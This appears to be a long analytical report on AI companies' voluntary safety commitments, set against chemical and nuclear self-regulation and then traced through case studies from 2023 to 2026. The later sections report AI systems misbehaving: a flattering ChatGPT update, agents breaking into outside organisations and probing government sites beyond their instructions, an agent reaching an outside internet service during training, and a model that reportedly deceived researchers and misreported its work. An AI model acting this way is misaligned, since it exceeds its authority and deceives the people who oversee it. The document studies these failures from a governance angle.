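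James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, sued to make the company's directors consider harm outside the company. He argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so the directors should weigh the damage their decisions did to the rest of the economy. In 2024 a Delaware judge dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to stockholders as owners of that one company. The business judgment rule still allows Meta's directors to avoid harming others, but doesn't require it. Since the safeguard at Meta is largely Zuckerberg's own judgement, one sign that it is failing would be if he started describing a risk as less serious just after a rival pulled ahead.

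After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, partly because they didn't want one company to control powerful AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google already owned and funded the laboratory, so DeepMind had little to bargain with. A developer that wants an independent body to enforce its promises should set one up before it needs outside funding.

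xAI shows how easily a company can drop a legal commitment. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that state records showed it had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. There had been no public announcement. The company has since merged with SpaceX. A benefit corporation in Delaware can also give up its status, if the board and holders of a majority of the voting shares agree. Anthropic's trust makes that harder, because it elects most of the board. Anyone relying on a company's legal form should look it up in the state's records from time to time.

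### Staff

Employees often know about a safety problem before any director does. Companies therefore set up channels for reporting concerns, and some laws now protect whistleblowers who use them. Reports need to reach someone who can act on them and has no stake in the launch. If they go only to the manager responsible for meeting the launch deadline, staff will soon stop using the channel.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to disparage it, and could cancel the shares of those who refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. When the news site Vox published the terms, OpenAI dropped them within days. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies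 to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and go public if that failed. In October, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. Employees who go to journalists have usually given up on the internal channel, so a run of leaks about safety is a sign that the channel isn't working.

A resignation may warn outsiders, but it also removes an internal critic. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Public pressure quickly changed the exit agreements, which were easy for OpenAI to drop, but Leike's resignation didn't stop the company from breaking up his team. If several senior safety researchers leave within a few months and the company doesn't replace them, the people who remain have probably lost influence.

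The most effective staff revolt at an AI company was against the board. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Many employees had a financial reason to want him back, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. They may also have thought the board was wrong, since it had explained its decision so badly.

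OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't run the company without its staff. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem. If they replaced the directors in order to remove Dario Amodei, and the other founders and most of the researchers threatened to leave, the trustees would have to back down or let the company collapse. Judging whether the trust could restrain Amodei would require knowing how many researchers would stay.

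Staff do better when they appeal to someone with legal power. In 2024 OpenAI proposed a reorganisation that would have ended the non-profit's control of the company. In April 2025 *Not For Private Gain*, a letter from a group that included former OpenAI employees, urged the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop it. Less than two weeks later, after discussions with both offices, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. The letter may have made little difference, because the attorneys general were already looking into the plan. But unlike a board that had lost its staff, the attorneys general could have taken OpenAI to court.

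## What responsibility programmes achieved in other industries

Most AI safety promises date from 2023 or later, so their record is short. Chemical manufacturers and nuclear operators have run voluntary safety programmes for decades, and researchers have compared what members promised with what happened at their plants. The best-studied case is Responsible Care, the programme that chemical companies set up after the Bhopal disaster.

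### What members of Responsible Care promised

Responsible Care began in the Canadian chemical industry in the mid-1980s. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, describes large companies that had concluded advertising couldn't repair their bad reputation, and feared that an accident at any small firm would discredit them all. The main American trade association adopted the programme in October 1989 and required it of every member. By 1990, 14% of Americans viewed the industry favourably, down from 30% ten years earlier.

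*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the American version, which had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes listed practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste, and a company could comply by phasing out a poisonous solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so. Instead, it relied on embarrassing laggards at meetings.

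The programme required member plants to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 a campaign group phoned 192 of these plants with nine questions about the policies. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*).

Many economists expect such a programme to fail, because dirty companies can join to hide among clean ones and members can do little without being penalised. Other scholars think peer pressure, new norms and shared know-how can make up for the lack of penalties.

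### Pollution

American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987, whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the emissions they would expect from a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry.

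The roughly 130 firms in the programme in 1990 were larger and better known than non-members. They were also in dirtier branches of the industry, and polluted more than other firms in the same branch. An outsider who took membership as a sign of a clean company would therefore have been wrong on average.

Members also cut their pollution more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by about 2. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have helped by turning campaigners' attention to the companies outside it. They were cautious about saying that it made its members worse. When they allowed for permanent differences between firms, members still seemed to improve more slowly relative to their branch, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. They were more confident that the programme hadn't made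 its members improve faster.

Companies choose whether to join, which complicates all such research. If companies that find it hard to cut pollution join to get advice, they will improve slowly, and the programme will look useless even if the advice helps. If companies that already plan to clean up join for the publicity, the programme will seem to have caused cuts they would have made anyway. Tarn's delayed medical assistant is an example of this second problem, because the company kept its promise but would have waited without one.

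Allowing for permanent differences doesn't fully solve the problem, because the estimate then depends only on the few firms that joined or left during the study. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also criticise King and Lenox's data on changes in plants' output. A plant whose output fell by 20% was supposed to report a ratio of 0.8, but might report 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used a different method, instrumental variables, to study 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. An instrumental variable here is something that makes a firm more likely to join the programme but doesn't otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, a company might join partly because its New Jersey plant is under heavy local pressure to clean up, and its Louisiana plant would then enter the programme for reasons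 unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants outside the programme should show the effect of membership. For firms with only one plant, they used other instruments, including whether the firm already belonged to the trade association before the programme existed.

They found that members' plants released 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership set a plant back by roughly four years. The method assumes that a cleaner process at one plant doesn't spread to the company's other plants. If it did spread, members would look cleaner than the programme had made them, so such spread can't explain why they looked dirtier. The exact figure depends on the choice of instruments, but neither pair of researchers found any sign that the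 programme reduced pollution.

### Accidents

The same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found the opposite for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* covers 2,963 plants over the same years and counts accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members had 1.59 such accidents a year for every 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for non-members. But members also tended to run more dangerous plants, so the researchers again needed an instrumental variable.

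"Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents" estimates that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. As an instrument for membership, the paper uses a rule that made companies install strict controls on certain hazardous air pollutants. Companies that mostly emitted these pollutants had to clean up anyway, so they could join at little extra cost and benefit from the publicity. The rule shouldn't have affected accidents directly, because the equipment that captures the fumes doesn't stop a worker from falling or a tank from overheating.

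The estimate is uncertain. It implies that members would have had 4.3 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, almost four times the rate non-members actually had. Chance alone could produce a result this large up to one time in ten, and most researchers want a stricter standard. The effect on fatal accidents was too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was only about 0.7 accidents per 100 plants. Li and colleagues argue that the rule on air pollutants should make companies less willing to join, not more, and they found no clear relationship in later years. The programme probably prevented some accidents at first, but it is hard to say how many.

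Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a plausible explanation for why the results differed for accidents and pollution. Accidents cost a company money through damaged equipment, lawsuits and insurance, and workers don't want to get hurt. Safety is also fairly cheap to improve, and chief executives paid more attention to it when they had to sign a yearly report and face their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often required new equipment, and some of the chemicals were unregulated, so a company saved little by releasing less.

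On this account, Responsible Care hardly constrained its members. It drew executives' attention to precautions that were already in the company's interest, which may have saved lives. It had no measurable effect when a precaution cost the company money and mostly benefited its neighbours.

### Compulsory audits

The trade association knew that critics distrusted self-assessment. In 1996 it introduced visits by industry peers, who didn't carry out audits or look for breaches of the law. In 2002 it decided to require certification by independent auditors. The requirement began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to obtain certification, which they had to renew every three years.

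The change let researchers test whether audits improved the programme. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010. They took the change in members' accidents after 2005 and subtracted the change among non-members, which removes the effect of anything that affected the whole industry, such as new technology. They found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants.

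In the raw counts from the 2014 version of the accident study, members' plants had 32 serious accidents in the ten years before 2005 and 23 in the six years from then on, so their yearly average rose from 3.2 to 3.8. Non-members' average stayed at about 6. Because there were so few accidents, the study's margin of error is wide, running from about half as many accidents at members' plants to about three-quarters more. The audits may therefore have helped a good deal without the researchers being able to detect it.

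Li and colleagues suggest that audits made no difference to accidents because companies already had good reason to prevent them. That can't explain the result for emissions, where members had plenty of room to improve. A more likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems, and a company can have a well-documented procedure for reducing its emissions and still choose a modest target.

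Government inspections may have done more. In the 2014 version, plants had fewer accidents after the workplace safety regulator had inspected or fined them. Part of the drop may be coincidence, because accidents trigger inspections and a plant rarely has two serious accidents close together. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members received fewer planned inspections, and possibly more lenient ones. A regulator that rewards companies for joining may therefore be giving up a check that works better than the programme, though members' overall chance of an inspection didn't fall.

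The association still reports progress. According to the trade site 3E, more than 150 companies took part in 2023, and certain emissions and injury rates fell. But for years pollution fell across the whole industry while members did no better than other companies, so a decline among members is weak evidence that the programme works.

### Why nuclear operators listened to their inspectors

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. A presidential commission had told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to the GAO, Congress's auditor. INPO was meant to go further than the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), not replace it.

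Every two years, INPO sends about 20 inspectors, some on loan from other operators, to each site for five or six weeks. The Oil & Gas Journal reports that INPO then grades every plant and that the chief executives of all the operators see the grades at a conference. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the head of a company with dozens of power stations says that he always knows what is going on at his two nuclear units but knows less about his coal-fired ones. The article attributes INPO's effectiveness to the involvement of chief executives and harsh private criticism rather than to federal authority or penalties.

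That is probably only half right, because the criticism was private but the operators knew the regulator could step in. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote a book on INPO and described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board and blamed senior management, and the chief executive left within months. A letter from a trade body rarely has that effect, but this owner already had a closed plant and needed the NRC's permission to reopen it.

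Insurance also gives each operator a financial reason to want strict inspections of the others' plants. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors have to contribute. Devanney, a partisan blogger who thinks little of the NRC, argues that Three Mile Island made operators realise they were insuring each other, and that this is why they founded INPO. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

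Operators could also lose their own plants because of someone else's accident. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* notes that operators recognised this when they gave INPO the authority to press individual members to change. Within about 14 months of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan had shut down all its reactors, including those the tsunami hadn't touched. American operators had little to lose by helping each other, because most of them sold electricity in separate territories at state-regulated prices.

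No study of INPO matches those of Responsible Care. Rees judged it highly successful, and Jeff Place of INPO, in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), calls the industry's improvement over 40 years "pretty remarkable" but gives the operators most of the credit. INPO's own effect is hard to isolate because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the regulator also became stricter after 1979. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid. The corrosion had gone on for years, and visits by both INPO and the NRC had missed it.

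The oil industry shows how hard it is to copy INPO. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill proposed a similar body for offshore drilling. Scientific American's *Safety First* pointed out that rigs vary more than reactors, that the companies might need an exemption from antitrust law, and that the American Petroleum Institute both wrote the industry's safety standards and lobbied for it. The industry still set up its safety centre inside the American Petroleum Institute in 2011.

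### Pledges and ratings

Most corporate responsibility programmes have no inspectors. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, declared that a company should deliver value to all its stakeholders, not only its shareholders. More than 180 chief executives signed the statement.

*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2024) compared listed signatories with other firms in the same industries. Signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often, emitted more carbon and relied more on government subsidies. The study found no evidence that they treated stakeholders better, either before or after signing. A fair comparison group is hard to choose, because signatories are unusually large and inspectors have more to find at a company with hundreds of sites. Even allowing for this, there is no sign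 that signing made companies more law-abiding.

*CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024) reports more favourable results for the same companies. Signatories were slightly more likely than other listed companies to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. They also had better environmental and social scores from the data company Refinitiv, both in 2019 and later. The two studies can both be right, because they measure different things. A regulator can record a violation without the company's agreement, whereas a rating depends partly on the policies a company has adopted and what it chooses to publish, so a company can score well and still break the law.

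CSR ratings from different agencies also disagree. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared the scores that six agencies gave the same companies. The average correlation between pairs of agencies was 0.54, and the lowest was 0.38, while credit ratings from different agencies correlate at above 0.9. More than half of the disagreement came from agencies measuring the same thing in different ways. One might judge a company's treatment of its workers by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. A researcher who uses CSR ratings to predict safety may therefore get different results depending on the agency.

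Product recalls seem a better guide to whether responsible companies make safer products, but a company may recall many products either because it makes bad ones or because it looks hard for faults and admits them. Some General Motors engineers knew about a faulty ignition switch for about ten years before the company recalled the cars in 2014, and the company's compensation fund attributed 124 deaths to the fault. A count of recalls in 2013 would have made General Motors look safer than a rival that had found a similar fault and promptly recalled its cars. A sound study would have to count faults that someone other than the company discovered.

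Similarly, an AI developer that withdraws a model or reports an incident may be more careful than one that has never done either.

### How far the conditions hold for AI

Responsible Care seems to have worked where precautions were cheap and accidents expensive for the company. Some AI failures are like this. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the developer may lose the customer, and the fix might take a few weeks of engineering. Making chief executives compare such failures every quarter would probably help. Holding back a profitable model, or using a fifth more computing power for monitoring, is more like cutting pollution, because the company pays and most of the benefit goes to others. Responsible Care gives little reason to expect a voluntary programme to lead companies to take such measures by itself.

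INPO's inspectors knew enough to argue with the people they inspected. The AI industry could find inspectors with similar expertise, since it has only a few leading developers and researchers often move between them. But nuclear operators could show each other how they ran their plants without losing customers, whereas an OpenAI engineer who spent five weeks inside Google DeepMind would learn valuable secrets. Equally expert independent evaluators working inside each company would avoid this problem. To have INPO's effect, they would also need to grade the developers and show the grades to all the chief executives.

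The audits in the White House Accord could be effective if auditors repeat a developer's tests and can say that a model should have failed, which would make them more like INPO inspectors. Checking only that the developer has a testing procedure is roughly what Responsible Care's auditors did, with no measurable result.

AI developers share a reputation but not the cost of an accident. They could create an arrangement like the nuclear industry's by contract, with each agreeing to pay part of the damage that another's model causes beyond what that developer's insurance covers. This would give them a strong reason to inspect each other. But careful developers would hesitate to insure careless ones, which would gain most from joining. Nuclear operators could not opt out, because the law required them all to contribute.

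The backing of a regulator is the hardest condition to reproduce voluntarily. No American agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors, so if a developer ignored an industry inspector's criticism, the inspector would have no comparable authority to turn to. Publishing the criticism would hurt some companies, especially those with cautious business customers, but the inspector might then struggle to get frank answers on the next visit. That is a good reason for INPO to keep its grades private and leave penalties to others.

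It would also be difficult to find out whether an AI programme worked. King and Lenox could show Responsible Care's weakness only because the law made members and non-members report the same chemicals in the same way, and they doubted that anyone could repeat the study in most other industries. AI has no comparable public record. Catastrophes are also too rare to judge a programme by, so researchers would need figures on smaller failures, such as how often an agent exceeds its permissions or a weapons filter misses a dangerous request. If developers began publishing these figures before they joined a programme, outsiders could at least compare each company's record before and after joining.

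## What AI companies did when safety and business conflicted

The AI industry has no public record like the chemical industry's emissions reports, so researchers have mostly scored what AI companies publish about themselves. These scores show which companies explain their safety work. To learn whether a promise changes what a company does, researchers have to look at particular decisions, preferably those where keeping the promise cost the company money.

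### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test their models for dangers such as help with weapons and hacking, to share what they learned about risks, to guard unreleased model weights against theft, and to reward outsiders who found flaws. The other four concerned public trust and included marking AI-generated images and audio, and publishing each model's abilities and limits. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

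The White House set up no way of checking whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the commitments, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to the staff who need it. They then looked for evidence in documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point for an indicator only if they found a document showing that it was doing what the indicator described.

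The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%.

Companies scored lowest on guarding model weights, with an average of 17%, or eight of the 48 points available to the 16 companies across three indicators. Eleven companies earned none. A zero does not necessarily mean that a company's security was poor. Some signatories, such as Adobe and Palantir, are not mainly model developers. Meta gave away the weights of its main models at the time, though it still had unreleased ones to protect. Companies with good security may also keep the details private to avoid helping thieves, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

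The promises were also narrow. The first seven signatories made them only for models more powerful than any already released, so one of these companies could have launched a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it and still kept its word. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, which is a better rule for companies behind the leaders.

### Other ratings, and what they leave out

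*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study by the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the wording of twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, for a policy it has since replaced. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The low scores are not surprising, because the older industries have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could do much better without inventing new practices.

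The companies' weakest areas included those that matter most when a launch is at stake. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and seven gave internal auditors no role. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification.

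Two broader ratings appeared in December 2025. In the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, outside experts grade companies on their safety work. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+, the highest grade, and none of the eight companies got better than a D for its plans to keep very capable AI under control. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academics at Stanford and other universities, gives companies points for disclosing how they build and sell their models. Its average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, although the researchers had also revised the criteria. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. IBM's models are far from the most capable, so it has little to lose by being open about them, and its score is weak evidence of how the leading developers behave.

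None of these scores shows that a commitment changed a decision. Wang and colleagues searched for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, half a year before the first commitments. OpenAI had already hired outside experts to look for dangers in GPT-4 before launching it that March, so it could earn a point for outside testing without changing its practices. The researchers recommend that companies report what they did after making a commitment, so that outsiders can tell whether it changed their behavior.

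Companies also control the evidence used to score them. Wang and colleagues left out leaks and press reports, which is fair because companies get unequal coverage, but it means that a company can't lose points for breaking a promise unless it discloses the breach itself. Stelling and colleagues scored the text of the frameworks and acknowledge that what a company documents may differ from what it does. A company could therefore score well while ignoring its own policy.

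### OpenAI's flattering update, April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to praise almost anything its users told it. Some users posted conversations in which it congratulated them on stopping their medication. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, already said that they shouldn't flatter people. But this policy was decoupled from OpenAI's practice. Its pre-launch checks didn't include a test for flattery, so they couldn't stop a launch for breaking the rule.

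OpenAI explained the decision in a post in May. Its standard tests had gone well, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway and later called that the wrong decision. In November 2025 *The New York Times* reported that users who tried the new version were also more likely to come back every day, which was a commercial reason to weigh the test results and user data more heavily than the testers' concerns.

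OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after launching it. This was easy to do because the company had an older version ready and people were mocking the new one all over social media. Keeping the flattering version might have hurt the business more than withdrawing it, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if customers loved a harmful product.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a companion. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and it kept the model in ChatGPT until February 2026. By then, some families were suing the company over the model's conversations with vulnerable users. The restored version was not the April update that OpenAI had withdrawn for being too flattering, but it was still known for being agreeable.

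The most useful result was OpenAI's new commitment, in the May post, to block a launch over issues such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when the problem was hard to measure and tests with users looked good. Until then, people who thought the model felt wrong had no rule to cite when test results were favourable.

### Anthropic's stricter safeguards, May 2025

Anthropic's commitment was much clearer, because its policy at the time required ASL-3 safeguards for the release of any model close to the danger thresholds. In tests before the launch of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. It launched the model with the safeguards on 22 May 2025, but said it had not established that the model needed them.

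The safeguards were expensive. The main one was a set of filters that check conversations for help with these weapons. A January 2025 Anthropic paper reported that an earlier version of the filters increased the computing power needed by about 24% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. Customers gained almost nothing from the filters, no incident had embarrassed Anthropic, and no American law required them.

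Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to pay that much, except that a reputation for caution helps it recruit staff and win over governments. Other companies' behaviour gives some idea of what it might have done without a written threshold. OpenAI, which also had one, took a similar precaution in July 2025 when it released an agent that could use a computer. xAI released Grok 4 the same month without publishing a safety report, and researchers at rival companies publicly criticised xAI. The companies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a written threshold made a difference.

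The case is weaker because Anthropic had made the promise easier to keep by narrowing its security standard that month, and because outsiders don't know whether the launch had to wait for the safeguards. Anthropic had been preparing them for months, and they may have used computing power without delaying the launch.

In January 2026 Anthropic also described cheaper filters, which added only about 1% to computing use and refused far fewer harmless requests than the earlier ones. The company was already paying to run the expensive filters, so its engineers had a strong reason to look for a cheaper method.

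### Grok's images, January 2026

In late December 2025 the social network X made it easy to edit photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI. Users soon produced sexualised pictures of women, and in some cases children, without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

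xAI's terms already banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. But these were rules for users, and the company had not promised that Grok would refuse. Its safety framework dealt mainly with weapons, hacking and loss of control. It had never signed the 2023 White House commitments, which mention protecting children.

Refusing the requests would have been technically easy, since other companies' image generators already refused them. But it would have hurt xAI's business, because the company sold Grok as less restricted than its rivals and had launched a "spicy" setting for videos the previous summer. Investors didn't object, and on 6 January, in the middle of the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion.

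The company first responded on 9 January by limiting image editing on X to paying subscribers. This made abusers easier to identify, but it also meant that X was selling the feature. Over the next few days Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British communications regulator opened an investigation. California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. That day X said that Grok would no longer edit pictures to put real people in revealing clothes, whether or not the user paid. In February Reuters journalists found that Grok still sometimes produced such images, even when they told it that the person had not agreed.

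X seems to have acted because of governments. It had known about the images for about two weeks, and its only voluntary step had been to charge for them.

### The first pause at OpenAI, summer 2026

The training pauses of 2026 were more expensive, and their causes are harder to identify. The first had two causes, the Hugging Face breach in July and a new model, Astra, which OpenAI suspected was dangerously good at hacking.

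OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered Astra because the framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) adds that the framework calls for halting development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. The word "specified" makes this requirement weak, because OpenAI could arguably comply just by writing the safeguards down.

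On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI published this finding itself, and Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach.

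The breach led to a separate two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when its largest planned training run was still on hold. It said that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave a figure only for extra monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as partial, because smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. The pause therefore slowed OpenAI's progress on future models while it went on earning money from existing ones.

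OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI had some evidence for this. In a test that gave models a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

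This is fairly close to what a commitment should do. The framework specified an event in advance, OpenAI reported that the event might have happened, and it gave up some speed and sales. But OpenAI also chose the tests and, 25 days after first raising the alarm, decided that Astra had passed. In the meantime, it had started rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

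### Anthropic's partial pause

In late July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had similarly got into the systems of three organisations during tests, as B360 Nepal's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after its tools launched cyberattack* reports. In mid-August it said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, because Anthropic had usually been more cautious than OpenAI in public. Anthropic also had the highest score in SaferAI's ratings, so anyone who used those ratings to predict which company would pause first would have been wrong.

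On 31 August, in a post called "Improving our alignment and security efforts", Anthropic said that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) mentions the pause in some of Anthropic's training. This pause doesn't contradict the mid-August statement, which was about pausing the most capable models altogether.

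Anthropic's policy probably didn't require this pause, since neither of the situations in which version 3 commits the company to a delay clearly existed in August 2026. The company therefore seems to have done more than it had promised. But it had also just disclosed three intrusions, which gave it reasons to pause unrelated to the policy.

### The second pause at OpenAI

OpenAI had judged its controls good enough in August, but they failed within a month. About three weeks after the company restarted its large training run, an agent in training reached an outside internet service that it should not have been able to reach. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and temporarily stopped using them internally.

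Reports differ on whether OpenAI decided to pause training before or after it disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. OpenAI announced the pause the same day. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report, places the decision hours after the disclosure, which makes it look like a response to bad publicity. But ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. By that account, the pause began about 20 September, before the public knew what the agents had done. Both accounts may be partly right if OpenAI stopped the affected run first and the others later in the week.

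OpenAI had said that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It resumed six days after that statement and announced this on 23 October. Before resuming, it had AI agents look for ways out of its training environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and cut off internet access while training its most capable models.

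OpenAI's restriction on internet access during frontier model training probably slows learning for models that will work on the web, since they can't practise there. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) describes the restriction as one of several new safety measures after a series of incidents. OpenAI has given no end date or criteria for lifting it, so the company can keep it for years or end it next month by declaring that its safeguards have improved.

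### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

In the same week as the second pause, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October as a major improvement at working without human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what work it had done.

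The decision fits OpenAI's May 2025 promise to block launches over deception and unreliability, even when people who try the model like it. This is probably the best match between an OpenAI promise and a later decision that had a downside for the company.

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI less than it might seem, though. GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only that month, and in October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it says performs as well as GPT-6 Astra on a set of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. Customers therefore still had new models to buy. An agent that exceeds its authority and misreports its work is also a bad product, and a company that gave it access to its accounts would soon want a refund. Like Tarn's medical assistant, GPT-6.1 Astra might have gone unreleased even without a safety policy.

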